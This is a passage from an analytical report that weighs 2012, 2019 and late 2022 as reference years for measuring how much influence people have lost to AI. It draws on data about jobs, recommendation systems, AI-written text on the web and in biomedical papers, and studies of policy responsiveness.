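The human share of bids and offers had therefore fallen a long way by 2012, but trading volume exaggerates the loss of human influence. Haynes and Roberts found that automated traders often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while people usually held theirs much longer. A program that buys and sells the same contract 200 times a day adds far more to volume than a pension fund manager who buys once and holds for a month, although the manager's decision may matter more. The CFTC also counted programs that learn from data together with those that follow a trader's written rules, so the series can show how much trading people had handed to software by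 late 2012, but not how much they had handed to AI.

For online activity, 2012 is already late for a pre-AI reference year. Facebook had moved its news feed to machine learning in 2011. Google researchers reported in 2010 that recommendations produced about 60% of the clicks on videos from YouTube's home page, and in March 2012 YouTube began favouring videos that would keep people watching over those that only attracted clicks. In April 2012 Netflix's engineers wrote that 75% of what people watched came from some sort of recommendation. That figure probably includes viewers who opened Netflix to watch a particular series and found it among the suggestions. Even so, an indicator with a 2012 baseline could record little of the shift from people choosing what to watch to recommendation systems choosing for them.

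### Which indicators have data for 2012

Official statistics cover 2012 well. The United States has figures for labour's share of output, employment by industry, union membership and major strikes, all collected the same way in the years before and after. British surveys of how much control people have over their work include one for 2012 but none for 2019.

An analyst can also reconstruct some indicators that nobody was tracking in 2012. The laws in force that year are still on record, so anyone can measure their complexity now with the method they prefer. Opinion polls and voting records also survive.

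Records of individual decisions are much harder to recover. No public source shows what each Facebook user would have seen in 2012 without machine learning, or how many corporate decisions were made by software. Companies such as Netflix have given one-off figures without publishing how they calculated them.

The year 2012 was also unusual for jobs, because the United States was still recovering from the 2008 recession and many people could not find work. An employment indicator that starts in 2012 would therefore count several years of ordinary recovery as a gain in human influence. For strikes, however, 2012 was a typical year and 2019 was not.

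### The case for 2019

Unemployment in 2019 was low, the pandemic had not started, and official statistics were at least as good as in 2012. Very few people were using AI to write, since GPT-2 was new and mostly researchers and enthusiasts used it.

AI was also rare in workplaces. A Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms found that fewer than 6% used machine learning or related technologies, such as machine vision, in 2017. Large firms were more likely to use them, so adoption weighted by employment was about 18%. That figure measures employment at firms that used AI rather than the share of work AI did, so a company with 10,000 staff counted in full even if it had only one such system. 2019 therefore passes the timing test fairly comfortably for office employment.

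It is a much worse baseline for what people see online. By the companies' own figures, learned systems had a very large role by then:

| Date of statement | Company | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Netflix | 75% of viewing came from recommendations |
| 2015 | Netflix | Recommendations influenced about 80% of hours streamed |
| January 2018 | YouTube | Recommendations led to more than 70% of viewing time |
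| October 2019 | Google | A new language model would help interpret one in ten US searches in English |

The two Netflix figures differ by only about five points, so moving the baseline from 2019 back to 2012 would recover very little of the loss there. YouTube's 2018 figure measures viewing time and its earlier one measures clicks on the home page, so the two can't be compared. Language models that write were not yet widely used in 2019, but Google was already using a language model, BERT, to interpret what people typed and help decide which results they saw.

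One important change in feeds came after 2019. That year, most of what Facebook showed people came from friends, groups and pages they followed, and software chose among those posts. In July 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that about 15% of the content in people's feeds was recommended by AI from accounts they did not follow, and that it expected this share to more than double by the end of 2023. An indicator of how much of a feed comes from accounts the user chose could reasonably use 2019 as its reference year.

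### The pandemic in between

The year 2019 was mostly normal, but any comparison between it and the present spans the pandemic. American unemployment rose to nearly 15% in April 2020. Governments closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, which reduced individual control more than any AI system has. Employers then hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and many office workers never went back to the office full time. Comparisons that start in 2012 also span these events, but they include seven years of ordinary change beforehand.

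Remote work is particularly hard to separate from AI because the two affect the same people. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranked occupations by how easily people could do them from home and by how many of their tasks generative AI could help with. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Software developers and management consultants were near the top of both, and electricians and janitors were near the bottom.

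Several studies attribute weak hiring of young workers to AI. One of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22–25 in the most exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler suspected that remote work was a large part of the cause. Junior staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work remotely, so a company with remote staff has a reason to hire experienced people instead.

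They tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work and AI each seemed to explain a large decline when they looked at it alone. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen about five percentage points more in occupations with exposure well above average than in those well below it. When they included both causes, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

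Causes that overlap this much are hard to separate with any statistical method, although the result held up in several checks, including simulations of errors in the exposure measures. The result concerns only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and Lambert and Schindler say it does not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. But it shows how an indicator with a 2019 baseline could lead readers to attribute to AI a change that remote work caused.

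### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, uses the years before the pandemic as its baseline. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have about 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path, which leaves 1.5 million jobs "missing".

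The baseline here is a trend rather than the value in a single year. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, explained how such a calculation works when he made an earlier estimate for finance, information, and professional and business services. It comes down to this:

gap = jobs now − jobs in December 2019 × (1 + g)^t

Here g is the yearly growth rate before the pandemic and t is the number of years since December 2019. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses 1.9% for g, the rate from 2015 to 2019. For February 2026, the formula gives about 37.5 million jobs, about 3 million more than the actual number.

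The result is very sensitive to the growth rate, g. On Levanon's figures, lowering g by 0.1 percentage points removes about 230,000 missing jobs, and lowering it to 1.2% would halve the total. The rate depends on the years chosen. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes the 2008 recession, which probably makes its trend flatter, while 2015 to 2019 was all expansion. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a third estimate, 2.3 million missing jobs, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019.

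Comparing job totals gives a different result again. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that these industries had 34 million jobs in the spring of 2026, after losing 2% since April 2023 and gaining an average of 49,000 a month in the decade before that. Those figures imply about 29 million jobs in April 2013, and Levanon's imply about 33 million at the end of 2019.

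| What 2026 is compared with | Difference in white-collar jobs |
|---|---|
| Level in April 2013 | About +5 million |
| Level in December 2019 | About +1 million |
| Level in April 2023 | About −700,000 |
| 2005–2019 trend | −1.5 million |
| 2010–2019 trend | −2.3 million |
| 2015–2019 trend | About −3 million |

The estimates don't all cover the same jobs or months. The November total of 31.9 million is about two million below the spring figure, too large a gap to be a few months of job losses. But these differences in coverage cannot explain why some comparisons show millions more jobs and others millions fewer. Someone who subtracted the 2019 value would conclude that white-collar work had grown.

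The fall of 700,000 since April 2023 is a net loss of jobs. The 1.5 million also includes growth that the trend predicted but that never happened. The report describes this growth in terms of people who were never hired, rather than people who lost their jobs. Both numbers can be right, but neither is an estimate of the jobs lost to AI.

April 2023 is a bad reference date for that purpose because it was the peak, and measuring from a peak always gives the largest fall. This peak also followed two years of heavy hiring. Irwin and Brown report that the authors name the unwinding of pandemic hiring and higher interest rates as possible causes of the fall. The two Axios articles date the peak differently, one to November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the other to April 2023. A data revision or a slightly different list of industries could explain the difference, so it would be unwise to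 read much into the November date matching ChatGPT's release.

The trend has a different weakness, which is that it can't identify what caused a change in hiring. Extending it assumes that whatever drove hiring before 2020 would have continued, so the gap between the trend and actual hiring reflects everything that changed. According to Axios, American manufacturing had 18% fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000, largely because of trade with China and offshoring. Extending the 1990s trend would have shown millions of missing factory jobs, even though AI didn't cause the losses.

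Levanon makes a reasonable case that pandemic overhiring is not the whole explanation. White-collar employment had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022, the gap between employment and that trend has widened since, and the technology and media companies usually accused of overhiring account for less than a tenth of it. The first point depends on his choice of trend, however. Measured against a flatter trend, employment in 2022 could be above the line, which would look like overhiring. Levanon's *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core* shows that output in these industries kept rising while employment did not. He considers AI a plausible contributor but says the data cannot isolate its role.

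The timing also suggests several causes, one after another. According to an account in Axios, companies first cut staff they had hired too quickly, then streamlined their work in 2023 and 2024, and only in 2025 and 2026 began to save on labour because of AI or in expectation of it. If so, AI contributed only to the most recent part of the gap. An analyst could look for AI's effect by checking whether the gap grew faster after 2024, but remote work and interest rates would still affect the data.

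### Why a job count only stands in for influence

A lasting fall in the number of people employers need would be serious evidence of gradual disempowerment. But since April 2023, the rest of the American economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment has risen by about 3.7 million. Someone who takes a hospital job because no office will hire her may earn less or enjoy the work less, but an employer still depends on her.

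A job count can also stay the same while influence falls. If an insurance company keeps all 50 of its claims staff but has them approve decisions that an AI system has already made, employment doesn't change, but the staff lose much of their control over the work and the company could probably manage with fewer of them. Influence can rise without new hiring, too. A small firm might hire nobody new because AI lets its owner do work that she used to pay others for, which increases her own control.

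Workers can lose influence even if they keep their jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, argues in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown that tight job markets give workers options and let them demand better pay and conditions. When companies stop hiring, their existing staff lose some of that bargaining power. The voluntary quit rate would measure this power more closely than the number of jobs, and US figures exist for both 2012 and 2019.

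### Results by area

In this table, a pass on normality means only that the reference year itself was normal. Comparisons between either year and the present still need to account for the pandemic.

| Area | Timing | Measurement | Normality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office employment | Both pass | Both pass | Only 2019 passes | Shows demand for people's work, not their control over it |
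| Major strikes | Both pass | Both pass | Only 2012 passes | Unclear, since a low count can mean weakness or satisfaction |
| Who makes popular content | Both pass | Both pass, with AI's share near zero | Both pass | Clear |
| Who selects what people see online | Both fail | Company statements only | Both pass | Weak, because companies count recommendations differently |
| Futures trading | Both fail if all automation counts | Last weeks of 2012 only; the CFTC studies end in October 2018 | No obvious problem | Partial, because volume gives most weight to rapid trading |
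| Card payments | Both fail | Mostly sellers' figures | No obvious problem | Clear for who approves a purchase |
| Routine official decisions | Both pass, unless hand-written rules count as AI | Varies by agency | 2019 fails for Australian welfare debts | Clear where records show who decided |

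## Testing late 2022 as a reference year

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For measuring who writes text, 2012 and 2019 are both safely before AI, but the months just before that release are a better reference because they are more recent. Vocabulary, research topics and websites change every year for ordinary reasons, and a shorter gap leaves less of that change to mistake for the effect of AI. Choosing a reference year for work is harder, because employers were still adjusting after the pandemic in late 2022 and nobody knows how long AI should have taken to affect their hiring.

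### Text from before the release

After the first nuclear explosions in 1945, the air used in steelmaking contained radioactive particles that ended up in the metal. Makers of very sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older steel, often from sunken ships. In 2025 the programmer John Graham-Cumming publicised a website that applies the same idea to writing and pictures. It lists collections, such as an old copy of Wikipedia, that date from before AI-generated material became common in late 2022.

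*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article in a Harvard law journal's online digest, applies the steel comparison to a commercial problem. AI models can deteriorate if they are trained on text that other models generated, so companies that collected their data before 2022 have an advantage over newcomers. Someone building an indicator, by contrast, wants old text because it shows what writing looked like when people did nearly all of it.

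The comparison with steel isn't perfect. A laboratory can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel, but a text carries no reliable mark of its age, and according to the Harvard article, anyone can easily change a date stamp. An analyst therefore needs copies that an archive made at the time. The amount of AI-written text is also still growing, whereas radioactivity in the air fell after countries stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, and most new steel is clean enough again.

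An indicator also needs new measurements to compare with the old text. Robyn Speer's wordfreq project counted how often people use each word in many languages. According to the project's description, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the data is a snapshot of usage up to about 2021 and is unlikely to be updated again. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer writes that AI-written text has made newer counts unreliable. Speer adds that collecting text used to be uncontroversial, but people now suspect anyone who does it of training an AI model. The 2021 baseline still exists, but nobody will repeat the measurement in the same way.

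### Excess words in biomedical papers

Researchers estimated deaths from the pandemic by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected from earlier years. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to word frequencies in 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024, taken from the PubMed index.

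For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then projected that share forward from the last two years before ChatGPT:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

A word that appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022 would have an expected share of 13% in 2024. If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, the projection kept its share at the 2022 level instead of continuing the fall, which made an excess harder to find. The projection excluded data from 2023 because AI might already have affected that year's abstracts.

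A word's excess is the actual share of abstracts containing it minus the expected share. In 2024, the share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If AI caused this excess, people must have used it on at least 5.2% of abstracts. The real figure could be much higher, since AI may have edited many abstracts without adding that word.

To catch more of these, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 fairly rare words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. The two sets share no words, so their close agreement makes the estimate more credible. The average, 13.5%, is a lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts written with AI assistance and corresponds to at least 200,000 papers a year.

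Scientific fashions change too, so they ran the same calculation for every year from 2013. Before the pandemic, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. In 2021, 190 words showed a clear excess, but nearly all of them concerned the subject of the research, such as "remdesivir", a drug for COVID-19. In 2024 there were 454, and nearly all concerned style, such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. The pandemic made 2021 and 2022 very unusual in what scientists wrote about, but apparently not in how they wrote. The baseline is therefore normal enough for measuring style words, though it would not be for counting medical topics.

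### One word worked through

Three members of the same research group have since improved the calculation in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). They used about 1.2 million full papers from PubMed Central, a free online collection, and projected word use by extending a straight line fitted to 2018–2022.

Take the word "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. Subtraction gives an excess of 17 points, so AI had edited at least 17% of abstracts. But that figure is too cautious. Imagine 100 abstracts, of which 33 would have contained "these" without any help from AI. If AI edited 17 of the 100 and put the word into every one, about a third of those 17 would have contained it anyway, and the total would rise by only about 11. For the total to rise by 17, AI must have edited at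 least 25 abstracts, because two-thirds of 25 is about 17. As a formula:

minimum AI-assisted share = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Holzwarth and colleagues tried many sets of marker words and kept the one that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical error. Nearly every AI-edited text should contain at least one word from that set, so they treat the result as an estimate rather than a minimum.

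| Share with signs of AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The new estimate for abstracts in 2024 is more than twice the earlier lower bound of 13.5%, although the two collections of papers differ. In simulated papers with a known amount of AI use, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer. However, the simulation treated the human rate for each word as known, and in real papers that rate is uncertain. People may adopt AI's phrases in their own writing, or avoid words that now look like AI's. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that the projection becomes less trustworthy the further it gets from 2022. They think these changes in human writing are slower and smaller than the effect of direct AI editing, and point to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley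 in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing. This evidence supports the projection fairly well for now, but the same straight line would be a weak guide to how people would have written without AI in 2032.

The 89% figure counts every paper in which AI left a trace anywhere, so a paper with one paragraph polished by AI counts the same as one written entirely by AI. When Holzwarth and colleagues looked at random 255-word passages instead, the estimate for December 2025 was 68% in discussion sections and only 32% in methods sections. Neither the paper figure nor the passage figures measure the human share of the writing.

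Some of this use has probably increased people's control over their own work. A researcher in Seoul, for example, can now put her argument into good English without paying a translator. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Part of this difference may not be real, because native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting the words AI overuses.

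### AI-written pages on the web

Web pages from before the release can also show how often a detector is wrong. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Common Crawl, an archive that copies much of the public web about once a month. They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 copies made between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection program scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and they counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the page.

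In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed such signs, but the program also flagged about 1% of pages in the samples from 2021 and 2022. Although a few people were already using earlier models such as GPT-3, the Pew Research Center, which published the study, attributes most of those early flags to error. A more accurate commercial version of the detector flagged very few of the early pages.

With the 1% as the expected share, the formula for "these" gives (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (1 − 0.01), or about 9%, so errors barely affect the overall result. They matter much more where AI text is rare. In early 2026 the program flagged 0.76% of American government pages, or about five of 669. All five could be mistakes, since it had flagged about two of 445 in early 2021. Without the older sample, someone might conclude that AI was writing nearly one government page in a hundred.

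This check measures how often the detector mistakes human writing from 2021 and 2022 for AI text. The detector may make this mistake more often now if people have since begun to write more like AI. The check also can't measure how much AI text the detector misses, because that requires a collection of pages known to be written by AI.

Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, which keeps the overall figure low. Among pages in the July 2026 sample with a publication date after the release, 35% showed signs of AI. This figure is less reliable because only about 10–15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they aren't a random selection. The Pew Research Center notes that a separate study using the Internet Archive also found 35% for newly published websites. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), the marketing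 firm Graphite found that among online articles of at least 100 words, AI's share of new articles had reached 48% by the second year after ChatGPT's release and has stayed around 50% since January 2025.

If AI's share of new writing stopped growing tomorrow, its share of the whole web would keep rising for years as newer pages replaced older ones. An indicator of what writers are doing now should therefore use new pages.

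Kulveit and colleagues proposed a different measure, which tracks the content that people widely consume. The Star also reports an earlier Graphite analysis in which AI articles did much worse than human ones in search results, and people had written 86% of the articles that appeared there. AI may write half of what appears online but a far smaller share of what people read. Estimates of AI's current share range from 10% to 50%, but they all have a baseline near zero, so the choice of reference year doesn't explain the disagreement.

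Moving the baseline by a few months can change the results of cruder measures. Bestvater and colleagues also counted words that AI overuses, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", on pages published after the release. They found about 12 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023, 21 in the second half and 26 in early 2026. The rate has therefore more than doubled since the first half of 2023, but risen by only about a fifth since the second half. The figure for the first half comes from pages that had been online for a few months at most, so the sample was probably small and some of the early jump may be chance. A baseline from 2021 or 2022 would have been safer.

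### The mix of occupations since November 2022

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, uses November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, as the starting point for measuring AI's effect on work. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, its researchers reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should employ a shrinking share of the workforce. They measured how much the mix of occupations in the United States changed over the next 33 months and compared this with the changes as computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

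The usual tool for this is a dissimilarity index:

dissimilarity = ½ × (sum of the changes in each occupation's share of workers, ignoring plus and minus signs)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of workers have office jobs, 30% work in care and 20% in construction. Later the shares are 46%, 33% and 21%. The changes of 4, 3 and 1 percentage points add up to 8, and half of that is 4, so 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The formula halves the total because each worker who switches would count twice, once in the occupation they left and once in the one they joined.

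The mix has been changing faster than in the earlier periods, but Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes the researchers as calling this "not a large difference". They add that the faster change began before AI was widespread at work. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, an article on a financial website, reports that the picture was much the same in June 2026. Unemployed people from jobs that AI could affect were not taking unusually long to find work either.

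This is good evidence against mass replacement of workers so far, but weaker evidence about what will happen later. Computers changed office work over decades, and an observer three years in would have seen little of that change. The comparison also depends on choosing equivalent starting dates for the two technologies. The 1980s are a debatable start for computers because companies had been using them since the 1950s, and November 2022 may be too early for AI if most employers took a year or two to start using it.

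An index of occupations also can't detect changes within an occupation. If software companies replaced all their junior programmers with an equal number of senior ones, the index would not change.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen look for that kind of change in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (revised August 2026), using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compare employment by age.

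Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22–25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the more exposed groups ended with 89 and the others with 110, or about 19% fewer in the more exposed groups. Older workers show no comparable gap.

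The 16% figure in an earlier version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each employer. By the simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that the adjusted estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

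Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people. There is no sign that more young people are losing jobs they already have, so an indicator that counted layoffs would miss the gap.

The hardest question is whether November 2022 marks the start of an AI effect or only falls in the middle of something else. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had begun raising interest rates in March of that year, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling by the summer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen test several explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. This table uses firms with records back to 2018 and compares workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth:

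| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work explains some of the difference. Lambert and Schindler gave it a much larger role, even though the row for remote work uses their measure. This may be partly because they studied new hires in four countries rather than total employment at American firms.

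Education is the most serious problem, because allowing for it removes about half of the gap and leaves a result that could be due to chance. Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for young graduates, who hold most of the exposed jobs. Or AI may be reducing demand for the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which somewhat favours the AI explanation.

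Their best evidence for AI as the cause comes from how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in the same way where users mostly work through tasks with it. There is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would produce that pattern.

Pandemic overhiring is another possible cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, discusses this explanation in a policy brief but also sees some evidence that AI is reducing demand for young white-collar workers. The gap in the payroll data remains when technology firms are left out, but it is smaller in national surveys than among ADP's clients, so the payroll gap may not describe the whole country well. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a Brookings review of recent studies, calls claims about harm to particular groups of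 workers premature. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves describe their results as patterns rather than proof of cause.

November 2022 is a fairly good reference month for this series, even though the cause is unsettled. Young workers in exposed jobs had gained and lost ground relative to others during the pandemic, but by that month they were roughly back to their earlier position, so a 2019 baseline would give a similar answer. The same is not true of the total number of white-collar jobs, which was then close to its peak.

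Readers can only judge late 2022 as a reference year if they also see the years before ChatGPT's release. The monthly charts in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) follow a five-year sample of firms, so by late 2026 they show only about a year before ChatGPT. A chart that starts in 2018 would be more useful because it would show the pandemic swings and that the line was not flat before AI.

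### People wrote it, but software chose it

Late 2022 can thus date the arrival of machine-written text, and it is a usable starting point for some measures of work, but human influence was already incomplete by then. People wrote nearly every page in a 2022 web archive, yet many chose their headlines and keywords to rank well in search engines, because software would determine whether anyone saw the page. A 2022 web page is therefore not free of software's influence in the way that metal from a ship that sank in 1919 is free of fallout. An indicator that scored the page as 100% human would correctly identify who typed the words but leave out why they chose them.

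## Judging whether every past baseline already contains disempowerment

Search engines influenced what people wrote long before AI wrote anything, and bureaucracies, scoring systems and hand-written software had each taken away some control before that. Moving the reference year back excludes the later losses but not the earlier ones. Every past date may already contain disempowerment, and if so, an analyst needs to know what a comparison with the past can still establish.

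### How well society was working to begin with

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. They add in a footnote that they don't think these systems fully satisfy human preferences or are just or ethical. They mean only that some alignment exists and that AI threatens it.

"Fairly aligned" suggests that a society serves its people adequately, whereas "some alignment" is true of almost any society that keeps most of its people fed, including many dictatorships. The argument needs only the weaker claim, because people can lose whatever alignment they have. But readers who remember the stronger claim may take the present, or 2019, as an example of a healthy society.

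A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume this healthy start without showing it. It asks how anyone decided what counts as adequate alignment, and whether people's failure to change a system is supposed to prove they are satisfied with it. On this view, weak institutions and a poorly informed public are harms that already exist, not only ones AI might cause later, and they make societies quicker to hand decisions to AI.

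The essay makes the same complaint about *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), which states that institutions have historically aimed to maximise human welfare. Sahoo simulates how people's capacity to contest AI decisions declines once institutions stop using it. In the simulation, this capacity becomes unrecoverable in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with the usual proposals for oversight.

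A forecast like this depends heavily on its starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this capacity falls by 5% a year and people can't rebuild it once it drops below 40. They have about 18 years if it starts at 100, but only about 11 if it starts at 70. An indicator is less sensitive to the starting point, because it records the same 5% annual fall in both cases.

Falling literacy is some evidence that past baselines already contain disempowerment. In an international survey, the share of American adults with very low literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, so a late-2022 baseline probably describes a population that read less well than the 2019 one. But literacy is at most a prerequisite for influence. Researchers can test influence more directly in politics, by comparing what people wanted with what their government did.

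### Gilens and Page on who gets their way

The best-known attempt is a 2014 article by the American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether they favoured a specific change in US policy. For each question they estimated support among "average citizens", who were in the middle of the income range, and "economic elites", who were richer than 90% of the population. A household at that higher level had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, so these elites were well off but not extremely rich.

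They also worked out where 43 powerful interest groups stood on each proposal, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Then they estimated how much the chance of adoption rose as support went from its lowest level to its highest, where 1 would mean a rise from no chance to certainty:

| Whose support | Effect when considered alone | Effect when all three are considered together |
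|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Once Gilens and Page accounted for what elites wanted, knowing what average citizens wanted barely improved their predictions of policy outcomes. Average citizens seem to have a lot of influence when considered alone because they and elites mostly wanted the same things (the correlation between their views was 0.78).

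Their data also come close to the supermajority test of collective control. When 80% of the public favoured a change, they got it within four years only about 43% of the time, partly because the American system makes any change difficult, whoever wants it.

If average citizens had almost no influence between 1981 and 2002, a 2012 baseline for their relative influence would be close to zero, and AI could not plausibly be the cause.

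### Three replies

Peter Enns, another political scientist, replied in 2015 that policy can serve people who have no influence over it. Even when middle-income and affluent people supported proposals to different degrees, they usually liked the same proposals best. Policy therefore ended up about where it would have been if the government had followed only middle-income people. Gilens answered that this is democracy by coincidence, and that people in a democracy should get what they want because they want it.

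Omar Bashir criticised the statistics the same year, using simulated data to show that the main model tends to greatly underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. When two groups' views overlap so much, a calculation can easily attribute their shared influence to only one of them. He also pointed out that all three kinds of support together account for only about 7% of the variation in which proposals the government adopted, which is less than one would expect if elites were in charge.

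In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often each income group got its way. Majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so this could be an even split. Proposals that only the poor supported passed about 19% of the time, roughly half the rate for proposals that only the rich or only the middle class supported.

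Counting wins has its own weakness, because a proposal favoured by 51% of the affluent and 49% of the middle counts as a disagreement although the two groups hold almost the same view. In his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens looked only at proposals where support differed by at least ten points, and there the outcomes followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle. A group that opposes a proposal can also be counted as winning simply because most proposals fail.

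The replies are convincing against the popular version of the finding, in which the rich run the country and everyone else loses, but less convincing as evidence that people on middle incomes had influence of their own. A government that always did what the affluent wanted would still have given middle-income people what they wanted on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90%. The even split on the other 185 suggests that the real government did not always follow the affluent, but it doesn't show whose wishes the government followed instead.

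That distinction matters for the claim about alignment because Kulveit and colleagues define alignment by outcomes. Enns's result is decent evidence that American policy was fairly aligned, in their sense, with people on middle incomes, even if those people had little say. It also suggests that this alignment could be fragile. If AI lets the affluent earn their income without employing anyone, they and people on middle incomes may stop wanting the same policies.

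The studies support only a wide range for a baseline, in which the influence of middle-income Americans relative to the affluent at the end of the twentieth century was somewhere between almost none and about equal. They also cover only national policy, and only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, so they would miss any influence that kept an idea off the agenda.

### How far back the vote reaches

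Someone who thinks ordinary citizens had already lost their influence by 1981 will mostly find that earlier years were worse for voting. In 1780 about 214,000 people in England and Wales could vote, out of a population of around 8 million, or roughly one adult in twenty. Until 1872 British voters also had to declare their choice in public, so a tenant who could vote might still have had to vote as his landlord wished.

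The British electorate nearly tripled in 1918, from 7.7 million to 21.4 million, when Parliament extended the vote to most women over 30 and almost all men. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. In Mississippi, under 7% of eligible Black residents were registered before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and about 60% were registered two years later. Choosing the 1950s, when unions were strongest, as an American baseline would mean treating the exclusion of Black voters as normal.

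Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has the longest comparable data, with series for some countries beginning in 1789. Some items are factual, such as the share of adults with the legal right to vote. For questions of judgement, such as how free an election was, V-Dem asks several experts on each country and combines their answers with a statistical model that adjusts for some experts being harsher than others.

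V-Dem's electoral democracy index combines five scores, each from 0 to 1, for suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression:

electoral democracy = ½ × (the five scores multiplied together) + ½ × (their weighted average)

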